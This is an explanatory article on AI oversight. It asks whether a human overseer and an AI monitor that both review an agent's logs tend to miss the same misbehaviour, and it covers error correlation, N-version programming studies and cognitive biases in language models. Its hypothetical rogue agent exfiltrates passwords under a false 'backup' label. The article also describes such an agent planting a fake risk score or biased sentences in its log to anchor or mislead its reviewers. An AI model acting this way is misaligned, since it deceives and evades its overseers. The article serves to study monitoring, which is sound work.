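# Human-like and non-human errors in language models, and what they mean for catching a rogue AI

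## The question and the main views

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks with little human supervision, usually leaving a log of what it did. Suppose a company has an agent tidy its customer database overnight. In 399 of the log's 400 lines, the agent merges duplicate records, runs tests and deletes temporary files. In the remaining line, it copies a file of passwords to a server outside the company and labels the transfer a backup. In the morning, a person and a second AI system each read the log and decide whether the agent behaved acceptably. The company shuts the agent down if either objects.

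The person is a human overseer, and the second system is an AI monitor. If the agent copied the passwords to pursue an aim its operators never authorised, it is a rogue AI, and the label is a sign that it is hiding this. The overseer and the monitor can each make two kinds of error. A miss is clearing the log of a rogue agent, and a false alarm is flagging the log of an agent that is not rogue.

The company can learn very little about the person's worth as an overseer from how often the person errs. Suppose that out of 100 guilty logs the monitor misses 10 and the person misses 20. If the person's 20 include all of the monitor's 10, then ten guilty logs get past both readers, as many as with the monitor alone. If the two sets have no log in common, at least one reader catches every guilty log. If the errors are unrelated, the person also misses about a fifth of the monitor's ten, so about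 two logs get past both. The number of joint misses, meaning guilty logs that both readers let pass, can therefore be anywhere from zero to ten while each reader's own miss rate stays the same. Researchers express this overlap as a single number, the error correlation. An overseer who misses half of all guilty logs, but none of the monitor's ten, protects the company better than one who misses only those ten. Because an objection from either reader stops the agent, an overseer who catches nothing new still adds some false alarms.

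These calculations assume that the person reads the log unaided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns of "automation bias", a tendency to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny. An overseer who sees the monitor's verdict first may adopt it, and then both will miss the same logs, even if they would have read them differently. The harder question is what happens when both judge for themselves.

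### Language models and their errors

The monitor is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and the agent usually is too. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are often whole words and often parts of words. It is made of layers of simple connected units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. People don't write the model's rules by hand, so they can't look them up to find out where it will fail.

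In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress used to come mostly from larger models and more data, but since January 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This shift matters because one of the main arguments below depends on pretraining.

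A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm of logic, probability or consistent choice. For example, people who have set money aside for fun are more likely to buy a video when the alternative is worded as "don't buy it" than as "keep the money for other purchases", although the two are equivalent. It matters that the errors are systematic because two readers with the same bias will repeatedly misjudge the same logs, whereas their random errors would coincide only by chance.

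A shared error occurs when a person and a model both get the same item wrong. Making the same kind of mistake on different items does not count. For example, a person and a monitor may both trust official-looking labels too readily but be fooled by different ones. A non-human failure is a model error that people given the same item rarely make, such as miscounting the letters in a common word.

### Why a model might err as people do

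The obvious reason to expect human errors from a language model is that it learned from human writing. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) made the less obvious claim that a model would pick up human fallacies even from text in which people nearly always reason well. They based this on the erotetic theory of reason ("erotetic" means "about questions"), according to which people treat incoming information as raising a question and then try to settle it as directly as they can.

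Their opening example makes two statements about a hand of cards. The first is that it contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. The second is that it contains an ace. Most people conclude that the hand contains a queen, but this doesn't follow, because a hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen fits both statements. On the erotetic theory, the reader treats the first statement as a question about which pair the hand contains, and the second as a complete answer. The reader keeps the alternative that mentions an ace, drops the other, and concludes that there is a queen.

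The theory gives the same description of an inference that everybody gets right: if there is an ace, there is a king; there is an ace; so there is a king. The first statement raises the question whether there is an ace and a king or no ace, the second picks the former, and the reader concludes that there is a king. The same procedure produces both this inference and the one in the first puzzle, but only the conclusion about the king holds whatever else the reader asks. If the reader of the first puzzle had asked whether the king-and-jack hand might also hold an ace, two alternatives would have remained, and only one of them would have contained a queen. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica extend the account to probability and to choice, including the case of the video, where the thought that it would be fun settles the question in favour of buying until one remembers what else the money could buy.

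If the erotetic theory is right, a developer cannot remove the fallacies by selecting good text, because a model that has learned how people reason well has also learned the procedure that misleads them. The theory also implies that more training on ordinary human writing will not help much, but that prompting a model to consider more alternatives should. A rival view holds that human mistakes come from special-purpose shortcuts, separate from the processes behind sound reasoning, in which case careful selection of text should make them less common.

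In the company's case, either the nightly backup ran and sent out a large file, or somebody stole data and disguised the theft. The log shows that a large file went out. A reader who follows the erotetic procedure concludes that the backup ran, though a thief could also have sent a large file. If the overseer and the monitor both reason this way, they will both approve the log entry even if it records a theft.

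Koralus and Wang-Maścianica have since become more guarded about what goes on inside the models. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), written with three others, they note that an overlap in fallacies "does not by itself imply shared internal processes". They allow that developers may be training stronger models on human reasoning that contains the fallacies, or that post-training on human feedback may be making the models' reasoning converge.

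Post-training could also weaken the argument. A newsletter essay, *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, points out that post-trained models have not learned only to predict the next token. When training rewards a proof that checks or a program that runs, it favours any method that reaches the right answer, whether or not a human would use it. So the case for human-like errors is probably strongest for behaviour that still comes from human text, and it is hard to say from first principles how much of a current monitor's behaviour does.

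### Why a model might err differently

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) begins with safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who repeat a task for too long get careless, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. These safeguards work because we know from experience roughly when and where people make mistakes. Human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, so a mistake on one calculus question suggests that the person will make others on similar questions. Errors are also more common when people are tired or distracted. People tend to admit the gaps in their knowledge too, and someone who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know".

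Schneier and Sanders hold that language models break this pattern in two ways. Their errors are scattered seemingly at random across topics, so a model may be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models also sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. For checking the agent's log, the first difference is encouraging. A tired overseer is more likely to skim line 380 than line 12, but the monitor does not tire, and there is no obvious reason for its mistakes to fall where the person's do. The second difference is less encouraging, because a monitor that misses the password transfer gives no sign that its verdict on this log needs checking.

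The essay contains no measurements, and its description of errors as scattered fits poorly with other accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that they do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. They also do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, with unfamiliar interfaces and on unusual problems. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same assessment, gives counting objects as an example. These errors do cluster, though partly on tasks where nobody would expect human errors. An overseer would catch a monitor's misses at the overseer's usual rate if they were scattered at random. When they cluster, the rate depends on how hard the overseer finds those particular logs, and a log full of unfamiliar software may well be hard for both the monitor and the overseer.

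Others have taken the difference as good news. Reiter (2023), in *What LLMs cannot do*, concluded from a group of papers on the weaknesses of language models that models do not think like people in any sense, and that teams of people and models should therefore be able to do things that neither can do alone. But being different is not enough to make them complementary, since two readers can differ in many ways and still both be fooled by a misleading file name.

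Schneier and Sanders propose two lines of research, one to build models whose mistakes are more like ours and one to build new safeguards for the mistakes models make now. The first could help a person who is checking a model's own work, since familiar mistakes are easier to anticipate. But a monitor judges another AI's conduct alongside a human overseer, and more human-like mistakes could do harm there. If the monitor's misses shift from logs the overseer would have caught to logs the overseer would also miss, more misconduct will get past both.

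### Whether similar errors need similar thinking

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* ("LLM" stands for "large language model"), a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argues that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. Even if people and models made the same mistakes on many items, then, this would not show that they think alike. In the post's best illustration, a programmer works out in her head what a short computer program will print. A computer produces the same output by translating the program into machine instructions and executing them one after another, which has almost nothing in common with what the programmer does. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts what people write may do so by a different process from the one the writers used.

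The post then applies this to errors. There are many different ways to reach a wrong answer. If a model predicts text about as well as a person who is in a hurry or half paying attention, its mistakes will often look like that person's because their skill is similar. Some prediction tasks also have no clear right answer, which makes resemblance even easier.

This explains why readers make broadly similar errors better than it explains why they share errors. Two equally skilled readers will fail about equally often, but not necessarily on the same items, and if there really are many ways to be wrong, equal skill gives little reason to expect the same wrong answer. Adding that some items are hard for everybody would repair the argument. That is plausible but unwelcome for the company, because joint misses will be concentrated in the logs that are hard for every sort of reader.

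The forum member whose examples had prompted the post argued in the comments that a model should be compared with a crowd of experienced programmers making snap judgements, because a single person who has to write out probabilities will switch to slower, more deliberate reasoning. On this view, snap judgement in people and prediction in models may be the same sort of activity, and their errors would be alike for more reasons than that models copy human text. The member also proposed training a person and a model on a partly predictable sequence generated by some process, to see whether they make mistakes at the same points. If no human wrote the sequence, it contains no human errors to copy, so a match would be hard to attribute to imitation.

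The post's author found the idea interesting but doubted that any experiment on outputs could settle the matter without examining the mechanisms inside the model. Another commenter listed more than a dozen studies that compare language models with recordings of brain activity. The author took those as evidence about the parts of the brain that process language, a narrower subject than human thinking as a whole. The post is about predicting one token or a few, and deliberately leaves out the written intermediate steps that reasoning models now depend on.

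The company with the agent can ignore much of this, because it can test whether the monitor and the overseer miss the same logs without a theory of how either one thinks. The theory begins to matter when a new log is unlike all those in the test. If the monitor and the overseer made the same errors because both follow something like the erotetic procedure, they will probably keep doing so. But if they agreed because they were about equally skilled at familiar material, the agreement may vanish on unfamiliar material, and so may any pattern of useful disagreement. Someone raised this worry on the same forum in 2024, in a question titled *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from horror fiction, which people in the field use as an image for an alien mind behind a friendly manner. The questioner wanted evidence that a model whose output looks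 human would behave very differently in conditions far from its training.

### Both kinds of error in one model

All of these positions allow for a model that makes both human-like and non-human errors. Schneier and Sanders, who stress the weirdness of these systems, also list human-like faults in them. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the answer, as they do in opinion polls. Models lean towards familiar place names when the right answer is an obscure one, and some lose track of the middle of a long document. People who want a model to break its rules succeed with tricks that also work on people, such as posing as somebody else or passing the request off as a joke. They also succeed by spelling out a forbidden question in pictures made of typed symbols, which wouldn't fool a person. The same model can make the human-like error of concluding that there is a queen in the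 hand and, in its next reply, miscount the letters of a word. It learned the first error from human text, and the way it handles tokens explains much of the second.

It is more useful to ask which errors models make, and in what patterns, than whether they err like people. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* recommends this approach and makes fun of two stock characters, one who takes every model error as proof that there is nothing there and one who always answers that humans make errors too. For an overseer and a monitor, the question is what proportion of the guilty logs that the monitor passes the overseer would also pass.

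That proportion depends on which logs one counts, so it isn't fixed for a given model. A company that tests both readers on a thousand ordinary logs, with a few clumsy thefts planted among them, learns how much their misses overlap on clumsy thefts. The password transfer under a false label may belong to a different population of logs, where the readers share nearly all their misses or nearly none.

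## How shared error is measured

The claim that overseers and monitors make the same mistakes when they read agents' logs can mean three things. Both may have the same average bias, such as being too ready to clear a log. They may fail on the same logs, or they may give the same wrong answer when they fail. People often confuse these claims, but only failures on the same logs cause overseers and monitors to miss the same problems.

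The table below shows six guilty logs, one overseer and two monitors that the company might buy.

| Guilty log | Overseer | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | misses | misses | catches |
| 2 | misses | misses | catches |
| 3 | misses | misses | catches |
| 4 | catches | catches | misses |
| 5 | catches | catches | misses |
| 6 | catches | catches | misses |

All three readers miss half of the guilty logs, so they are equally biased towards innocence. Three guilty logs get past both readers if the company buys monitor A, but none do if it buys monitor B. Comparing only the average biases of people and models would not reveal this difference.

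Two systems that share a named bias may still make different errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) discusses doctors and language models that diagnose the same patients. Both are prone to anchoring, which means relying too heavily on an early piece of information. But the doctor fixes on a first impression, while the model's anchoring plausibly depends on the content and order of its prompt. They may therefore misjudge different patients, and the only way to find out is to test both on the same cases.

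When the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "not acceptable", two readers who are both wrong about a log must give the same wrong answer. With more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways. If the company also asks what the large upload was, the overseer might wrongly call it a backup while the monitor wrongly calls it a software update, and their disagreement gives somebody a reason to open the file. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, made this distinction for computer programs that fail on the same input, sometimes with different outputs and sometimes with identical ones. They counted both cases as failures because they had in mind critical systems where nobody could step in, but they granted that a detected failure is potentially less serious. The company does have people who can step in, so it should probably ask both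 readers for an explanation as well as a verdict.

### From miss rates to joint misses

Let p_h be the share of guilty logs that the human overseer misses, and p_a the share that the AI monitor misses. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one reader tells us nothing about the other, the joint miss rate is p_h·p_a. The error correlation φ corrects this figure:

joint miss rate = p_h·p_a + φ·√(p_h(1−p_h)·p_a(1−p_a))

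The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two readers' misses. The whole term after the plus sign is the covariance of those misses, which equals the actual joint miss rate minus the rate under independence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "excess joint error". To find φ, the company measures the joint miss rate, subtracts p_h·p_a and divides the result by the square root.

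Suppose the overseer misses 30% of guilty logs and the monitor 20%. The square root is then √(0.3·0.7·0.2·0.8), or about 0.183.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the monitor's misses that the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 (independent) | 6% | 70% |
| 0.41 | 13.5% | 32% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 15% |
| 0.76 (highest possible) | 20% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues measured the values 0.41, between people and models, and 0.60, between two models, over a mixed set of tasks. We use them here only as examples. The joint miss rate cannot exceed 20%, because the monitor catches the other 80%. φ cannot reach 1 in this example, because both readers would have to miss exactly the same logs, and their miss rates differ.

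The last column matters most to the company. This overseer catches 70% of all guilty logs, but at φ = 0.41 catches only about a third of those the monitor misses. Whenever φ is positive, a person's overall catch rate overstates how well they will do as a second reader.

A small φ can also look more reassuring than it is, because what it implies about shared errors depends on how common errors are. Amoei and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 1,000 diagnoses and finds that only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is then 9.5% and the model's 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in about 0.71% of cases. The actual rate is 2.1 times as high, but φ is only about 0.10. It is safer to report the joint rate alongside φ.

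Another common measure is Cohen's kappa (κ). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to find out whether people and image-recognition networks err on the same pictures, and called the result "error consistency". Each person and each network sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. The researchers then took a pair of judges and calculated the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong. Call this the observed overlap, c_obs. Two accurate judges will overlap a great deal by chance, since both are usually right, so kappa takes out the overlap to be expected from independent judges:

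c_exp = p_h·p_a + (1−p_h)(1−p_a)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A kappa of 0 means the judges' errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means the judges are always right or wrong together. At φ = 0.41 in the company's example, both readers are wrong on 13.5% of guilty logs and both are right on 63.5%, so the observed overlap is 77%. The overlap expected by chance is 62%, which gives a kappa of about 0.4. Kappa equals φ when the two judges have the same error rate and stays close to it when the rates are similar. Geirhos and colleagues chose kappa because earlier work had found correlation a poor measure of agreement. φ is more convenient for the company because the formula for joint misses uses it directly.

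The scoring records only whether each answer is right. If a person labels a picture of a car "dog" and the network labels it "chair", the two still count as agreeing on that picture. A high kappa is therefore evidence that two judges fail on the same items, but not that they give the same wrong answers. It also does not prove that they reach their answers in the same way, since different processes can produce the same output.

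Shi and colleagues also measure disagreements. They call the share of items that the human gets right and the model gets wrong the "opportunity", and the share that the human gets wrong and the model gets right the "risk". At φ = 0.41, the opportunity is 6.5% of guilty logs (the 20% that the monitor misses minus the 13.5% that both miss) and the risk is 16.5%. If the individual miss rates stay the same, each additional joint miss lowers the opportunity and the risk equally.

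The risk matters when somebody has to choose between the two verdicts, because choosing the human's may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always chose the right verdict when either judge gave it would beat the better judge by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 6.5 points. The company does not have to choose, because an objection from either judge stops the agent, so on guilty logs the risk does no harm and the overseer's contribution is exactly the opportunity.

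### Why judges who never confer err together

Two readers who work separately do not necessarily make independent errors. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in the case of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the finished versions decides the output. Software engineers had hoped that the teams' errors would be independent.

The same argument applies to overseers. For each guilty log x, let θ(x) be the share of all the people the company might hire who would miss it. This measures the log's difficulty. If the company hires two of these people at random and they never confer, the chance that both miss log x is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all guilty logs, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.

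Suppose half of the guilty logs are easy and 10% of people would miss them, while the other half are hard and 50% would miss them. The average miss rate is 30%, so if two people's errors were independent, both would miss 9% of the logs. Instead, both miss 1% of the easy logs and 25% of the hard ones, which makes 13% overall. The extra four percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across logs. Neither person has influenced the other, but a miss by one is evidence that the log is hard, which makes a miss by the other more likely. Eckhardt and Lee proved that errors are independent only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which is true of hardly any real task.

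In their model both versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For an overseer and a monitor, call these θ_h(x) and θ_a(x):

joint miss rate = average θ_h × average θ_a + covariance of θ_h and θ_a

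Because a covariance can be negative, two readers of different kinds can fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. Two readers of the same kind can at best match independence on average, since a variance is never negative.

Suppose half of the guilty logs involve unfamiliar software and half involve misleading file names. Human overseers miss 50% of the first type and 10% of the second, for an average of 30%. The monitor misses 20% on average, so if the errors were independent, both would miss 6% of the logs. If the monitor misses 30% of the first type and 10% of the second, it does worse on the same type as the overseers, and the joint miss rate rises to 8%. If it instead misses 10% of the first type and 30% of the second, the joint miss rate falls to 4%. Human-like errors are therefore bad for the company to the extent that they make θ_h and θ_a rise and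 fall together.

Improving both readers can also make their errors more alike. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Littlewood and a colleague examined a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If a company trained its overseers and its monitor on the same past thefts, both would improve, but their remaining misses could be concentrated in the kinds of theft that the training left out.

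### A test with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and put each finished program through its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

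Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply about 127 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The usual statistical test rejected independence (z = 100.5, against a threshold of 2.33). The faults that several programs shared appeared at both universities, so coming from the same university did not explain the pattern.

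Some of these faults look like typical human oversights. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which is consistent with difficulty belonging partly to the task.

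Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the programs were small classroom exercises, that the students had not followed proper development standards, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

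Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those for which the critics had published failure rates. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with none. On the identical faults, they replied that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input. In their data, many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Similarly, an overseer may clear a log out of trust in its labels and a monitor may clear it after losing track of a long file, so both miss the same theft.

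The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the one application they tested. A later NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 programs, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, provides some further support. According to Knight and Leveson, its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Knight was on the team that ran it, but so was John Kelly, one of the critics.

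A second opinion can still help when errors are shared. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000 on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 4 in 100,000. Voting cut failures by a factor of more than 15, but would have cut them by a factor of several hundred if the programs had failed independently. People are trying the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

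All 27 programmers were taking advanced computer science classes at the time. Knight and Leveson stress that their education and experience varied considerably, but they were all people writing in the same programming language from the same specification. That is closer to Eckhardt and Lee's single population than to Littlewood and Miller's two methods. The experiment shows that working separately does not make errors independent. A person and a language model differ much more than two computer science students do, but the experiment did not test whether those differences make shared errors less likely.

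### Why only guilty cases count

The formulas so far cover only guilty logs. Many studies instead pool all items and count every wrong answer as an error. Pooling can hide how much error is shared on guilty logs, which is what the company needs to know.

Suppose the monitor classifies 1,000 logs, 100 of which record wrongdoing. It misses 20 of those 100 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 900. The company is choosing between two overseers, Anna and Ben, who have read the same logs.

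| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty logs missed | 30 | 30 |
| of which the monitor also missed | 20 | 6 |
| False alarms | 70 | 70 |
| of which the monitor also raised | 0 | 14 |
| All errors shared with the monitor | 20 | 20 |
| Opportunity (all logs) | 80 | 80 |
| φ over all logs | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| φ over guilty logs | 0.76 | 0 |
| Extra guilty logs caught | 0 | 14 |

Anna and Ben have identical pooled figures. Each makes 100 errors, shares 20 of them with the monitor, and is right on 80 of the logs that the monitor gets wrong. But Anna corrects all 80 of the monitor's false alarms and catches none of the rogue agents that it misses, while Ben catches 14 of them.

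Anna's corrections don't spare the innocent agents either, because the company shuts down any agent the monitor flags. If she could overrule the monitor, she would prevent needless shutdowns, which may be valuable. But she still wouldn't catch any more guilty agents, and she might release the ten that the monitor caught and she missed.

Counting only guilty logs leaves far fewer cases. Amoei and colleagues point out that if serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital has to review around 1,000 to expect ten harmful ones, which is enough to detect a problem but not to measure it precisely. They suggest, for example, rejecting a model if it and the doctor err on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, even a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases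 and 60% of audits with 20,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. A company with a few dozen known guilty logs can notice that its readers miss most of the same ones, but it cannot establish that their misses are independent.

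## Anchoring, framing and other biases of judgement

A company with few logs of AI misbehaviour can look for hints in the much larger body of research on biases of judgement. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people for more than fifty years, and researchers now give language models versions of the same problems. If people and models share a bias, a human overseer and an AI monitor may misjudge the same kinds of log. Most of these studies measure average tendencies, so they can't show how often both would miss the same misbehaviour, but they can suggest where to look for such cases.

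### Anchoring

In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. It stopped at 10 for one group and 65 for another. They asked each group whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. The number acted as an anchor, shifting the estimates toward it even though it had nothing to do with the United Nations.

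A rogue agent could exploit anchoring by opening its log with a made-up line such as "automated risk score: 2 out of 100". An overseer who would otherwise have put the risk at 40 might then put it at 15. If the monitor anchors too, the false score makes both the monitor and the overseer more lenient.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, turned the wheel experiment into a three-sentence prompt. The prompt states that a roulette wheel landed on 10 (or 65), asks whether the percentage is larger or smaller than that, and asks for a best guess. Instead of reading off one answer, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability that the model gives to each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, rescaled these so that they add up to 1, and took their average:

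expected answer = Σ i · p_i

Here p_i is the rescaled probability of the answer "i%". If a model gives the answers "20%" and "40%" a probability of one half each, its expected answer is 30%. The anchoring effect is the expected answer after the high number minus the expected answer after the low one. This can detect a shift that a single answer would miss, such as when "30%" is still the model's most likely answer but "50%" has become much more probable.

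The six models, all small and openly available, ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Their expected answers mostly moved towards the anchor, but by widely different amounts. Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer, by deleting parts of the prompt in every possible combination and averaging the difference the anchor made. Models whose estimates rose with the higher anchor did not always show a larger contribution from it. Similar behaviour may therefore have different causes even among these models, which are much weaker than anything a company would now use as a monitor.

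Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The questions came from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues that presents each management decision in two versions. In one anchoring example, the control version asks which level of allocation the model chooses, and the treatment version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The model picks an option on a numbered scale. Kraishan asked every question ten times in each version and scored the shift:

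s = k · (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

The scale has n options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people. A score of 0 means the irrelevant detail made no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it moved the answer from one end of the scale to the other. The average score for anchoring was 0.16, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. All seven models averaged between 0.11 and 0.20.

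Kraishan tested no people, and the "human direction" label comes with the benchmark. The result supports the claim that models and people are biased in the same direction, but it doesn't compare the strength of the bias or show that the same items cause it. Even so, the case for shared error looks strongest for anchoring, because it has appeared in old and new models and in quite different kinds of question.

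### Framing

In the classic framing experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

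The wording of a log can also frame events. "398 of 400 operations completed without a warning" and "2 operations raised warnings" describe the same night's work, but an overseer may read the rest of the log more carefully after the second.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested models for eight biases, including framing. One example asks for a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and a surgeon with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second suggests that the positive wording influenced the answer, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive. Working with psychologists, the team wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each with 25 different sets of details, and worded every result at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts for each model. They ran 45 models, some at several randomness settings,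 and collected about 2.8 million responses. The models answered in free text, so a program inferred each choice from the options mentioned and the positive or negative words around them.

On average, models gave the biased answer in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Rates for the same bias varied widely between models. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave the biased answer to about 74% of the framing prompts, while the larger Phi-4 did so for about 18%. Larger models were generally less biased, though the paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about the size of this effect. More detailed prompts reduced availability bias by up to 14.9% but made models up to 8.8% more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain.

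The headline range is easy to overinterpret. Knipper and colleagues did not compare each answer with the answer to a neutral version of the same question, so a model that chose between the two surgeons at random would count as biased half the time. Some of their standards for what counts as bias are also debatable. One example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and counts it as a bias to guess that the one in dress trousers is the therapist, even though clothes are some evidence of a person's job.

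Kraishan's study does have a neutral version of every question, and it produced the opposite result for framing. The average score was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to −0.25, and all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people. The models were still sensitive to wording. Kraishan points out that a company that checks its monitor only for human-like framing bias will find none and miss an equally large deviation the other way.

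A reversed bias could help when an overseer and a monitor read the same logs. If a reassuring summary makes the overseer lenient and the monitor strict, and an alarming one does the reverse, they will both miss the same problem less often than two independent readers would. But it would be rash to count on this, because the result rests on five framing questions, and Malberg and colleagues had earlier reported mostly human-like biases using the full benchmark those questions came from. Kraishan suggests that the disagreement could come from collecting ten answers per question instead of one, from the small sample of questions, or from the newer models, but the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

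### Confirmation bias, loss aversion and availability

Kraishan scored four other biases in the same way, again with five questions each.

| Bias | Tendency in people | Mean score | 95% interval | Models in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | Equivalent wordings lead to different choices | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 | 0 of 7 |
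| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 | 0 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 | 0 of 7 |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 | 1 of 7 |

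Only anchoring and framing differ reliably from zero after a correction for testing six biases at once. Loss aversion has the largest average, but the results vary so much across its five questions that the interval includes zero.

Whether loss aversion counts as an error also depends on the norm used to judge it. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, the choice is between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count the safe choice as biased. Kraishan suggests that models which always choose the option with the higher average payoff would produce the reversal in the table. Such a model differs from most people, but it isn't obviously the one making a mistake. An overseer who gives extra weight to the worst outcome might be safer than a monitor that balances a small chance of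 theft against a night of useful work.

A reader with confirmation bias could decide at line 12 that the agent is doing routine maintenance, then take every later line as support. The scores above give no reason to expect this bias in the monitor. Phi-4 and Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer to only about 1% of Knipper and colleagues' confirmation prompts.

Biased text in the prompt can still make a model less accurate. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added a sentence expressing confirmation or availability bias to the end of two-option questions. Accuracy fell for all the models they tried, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the company's case, the agent writes much of what the monitor reads, so the agent can add such sentences itself.

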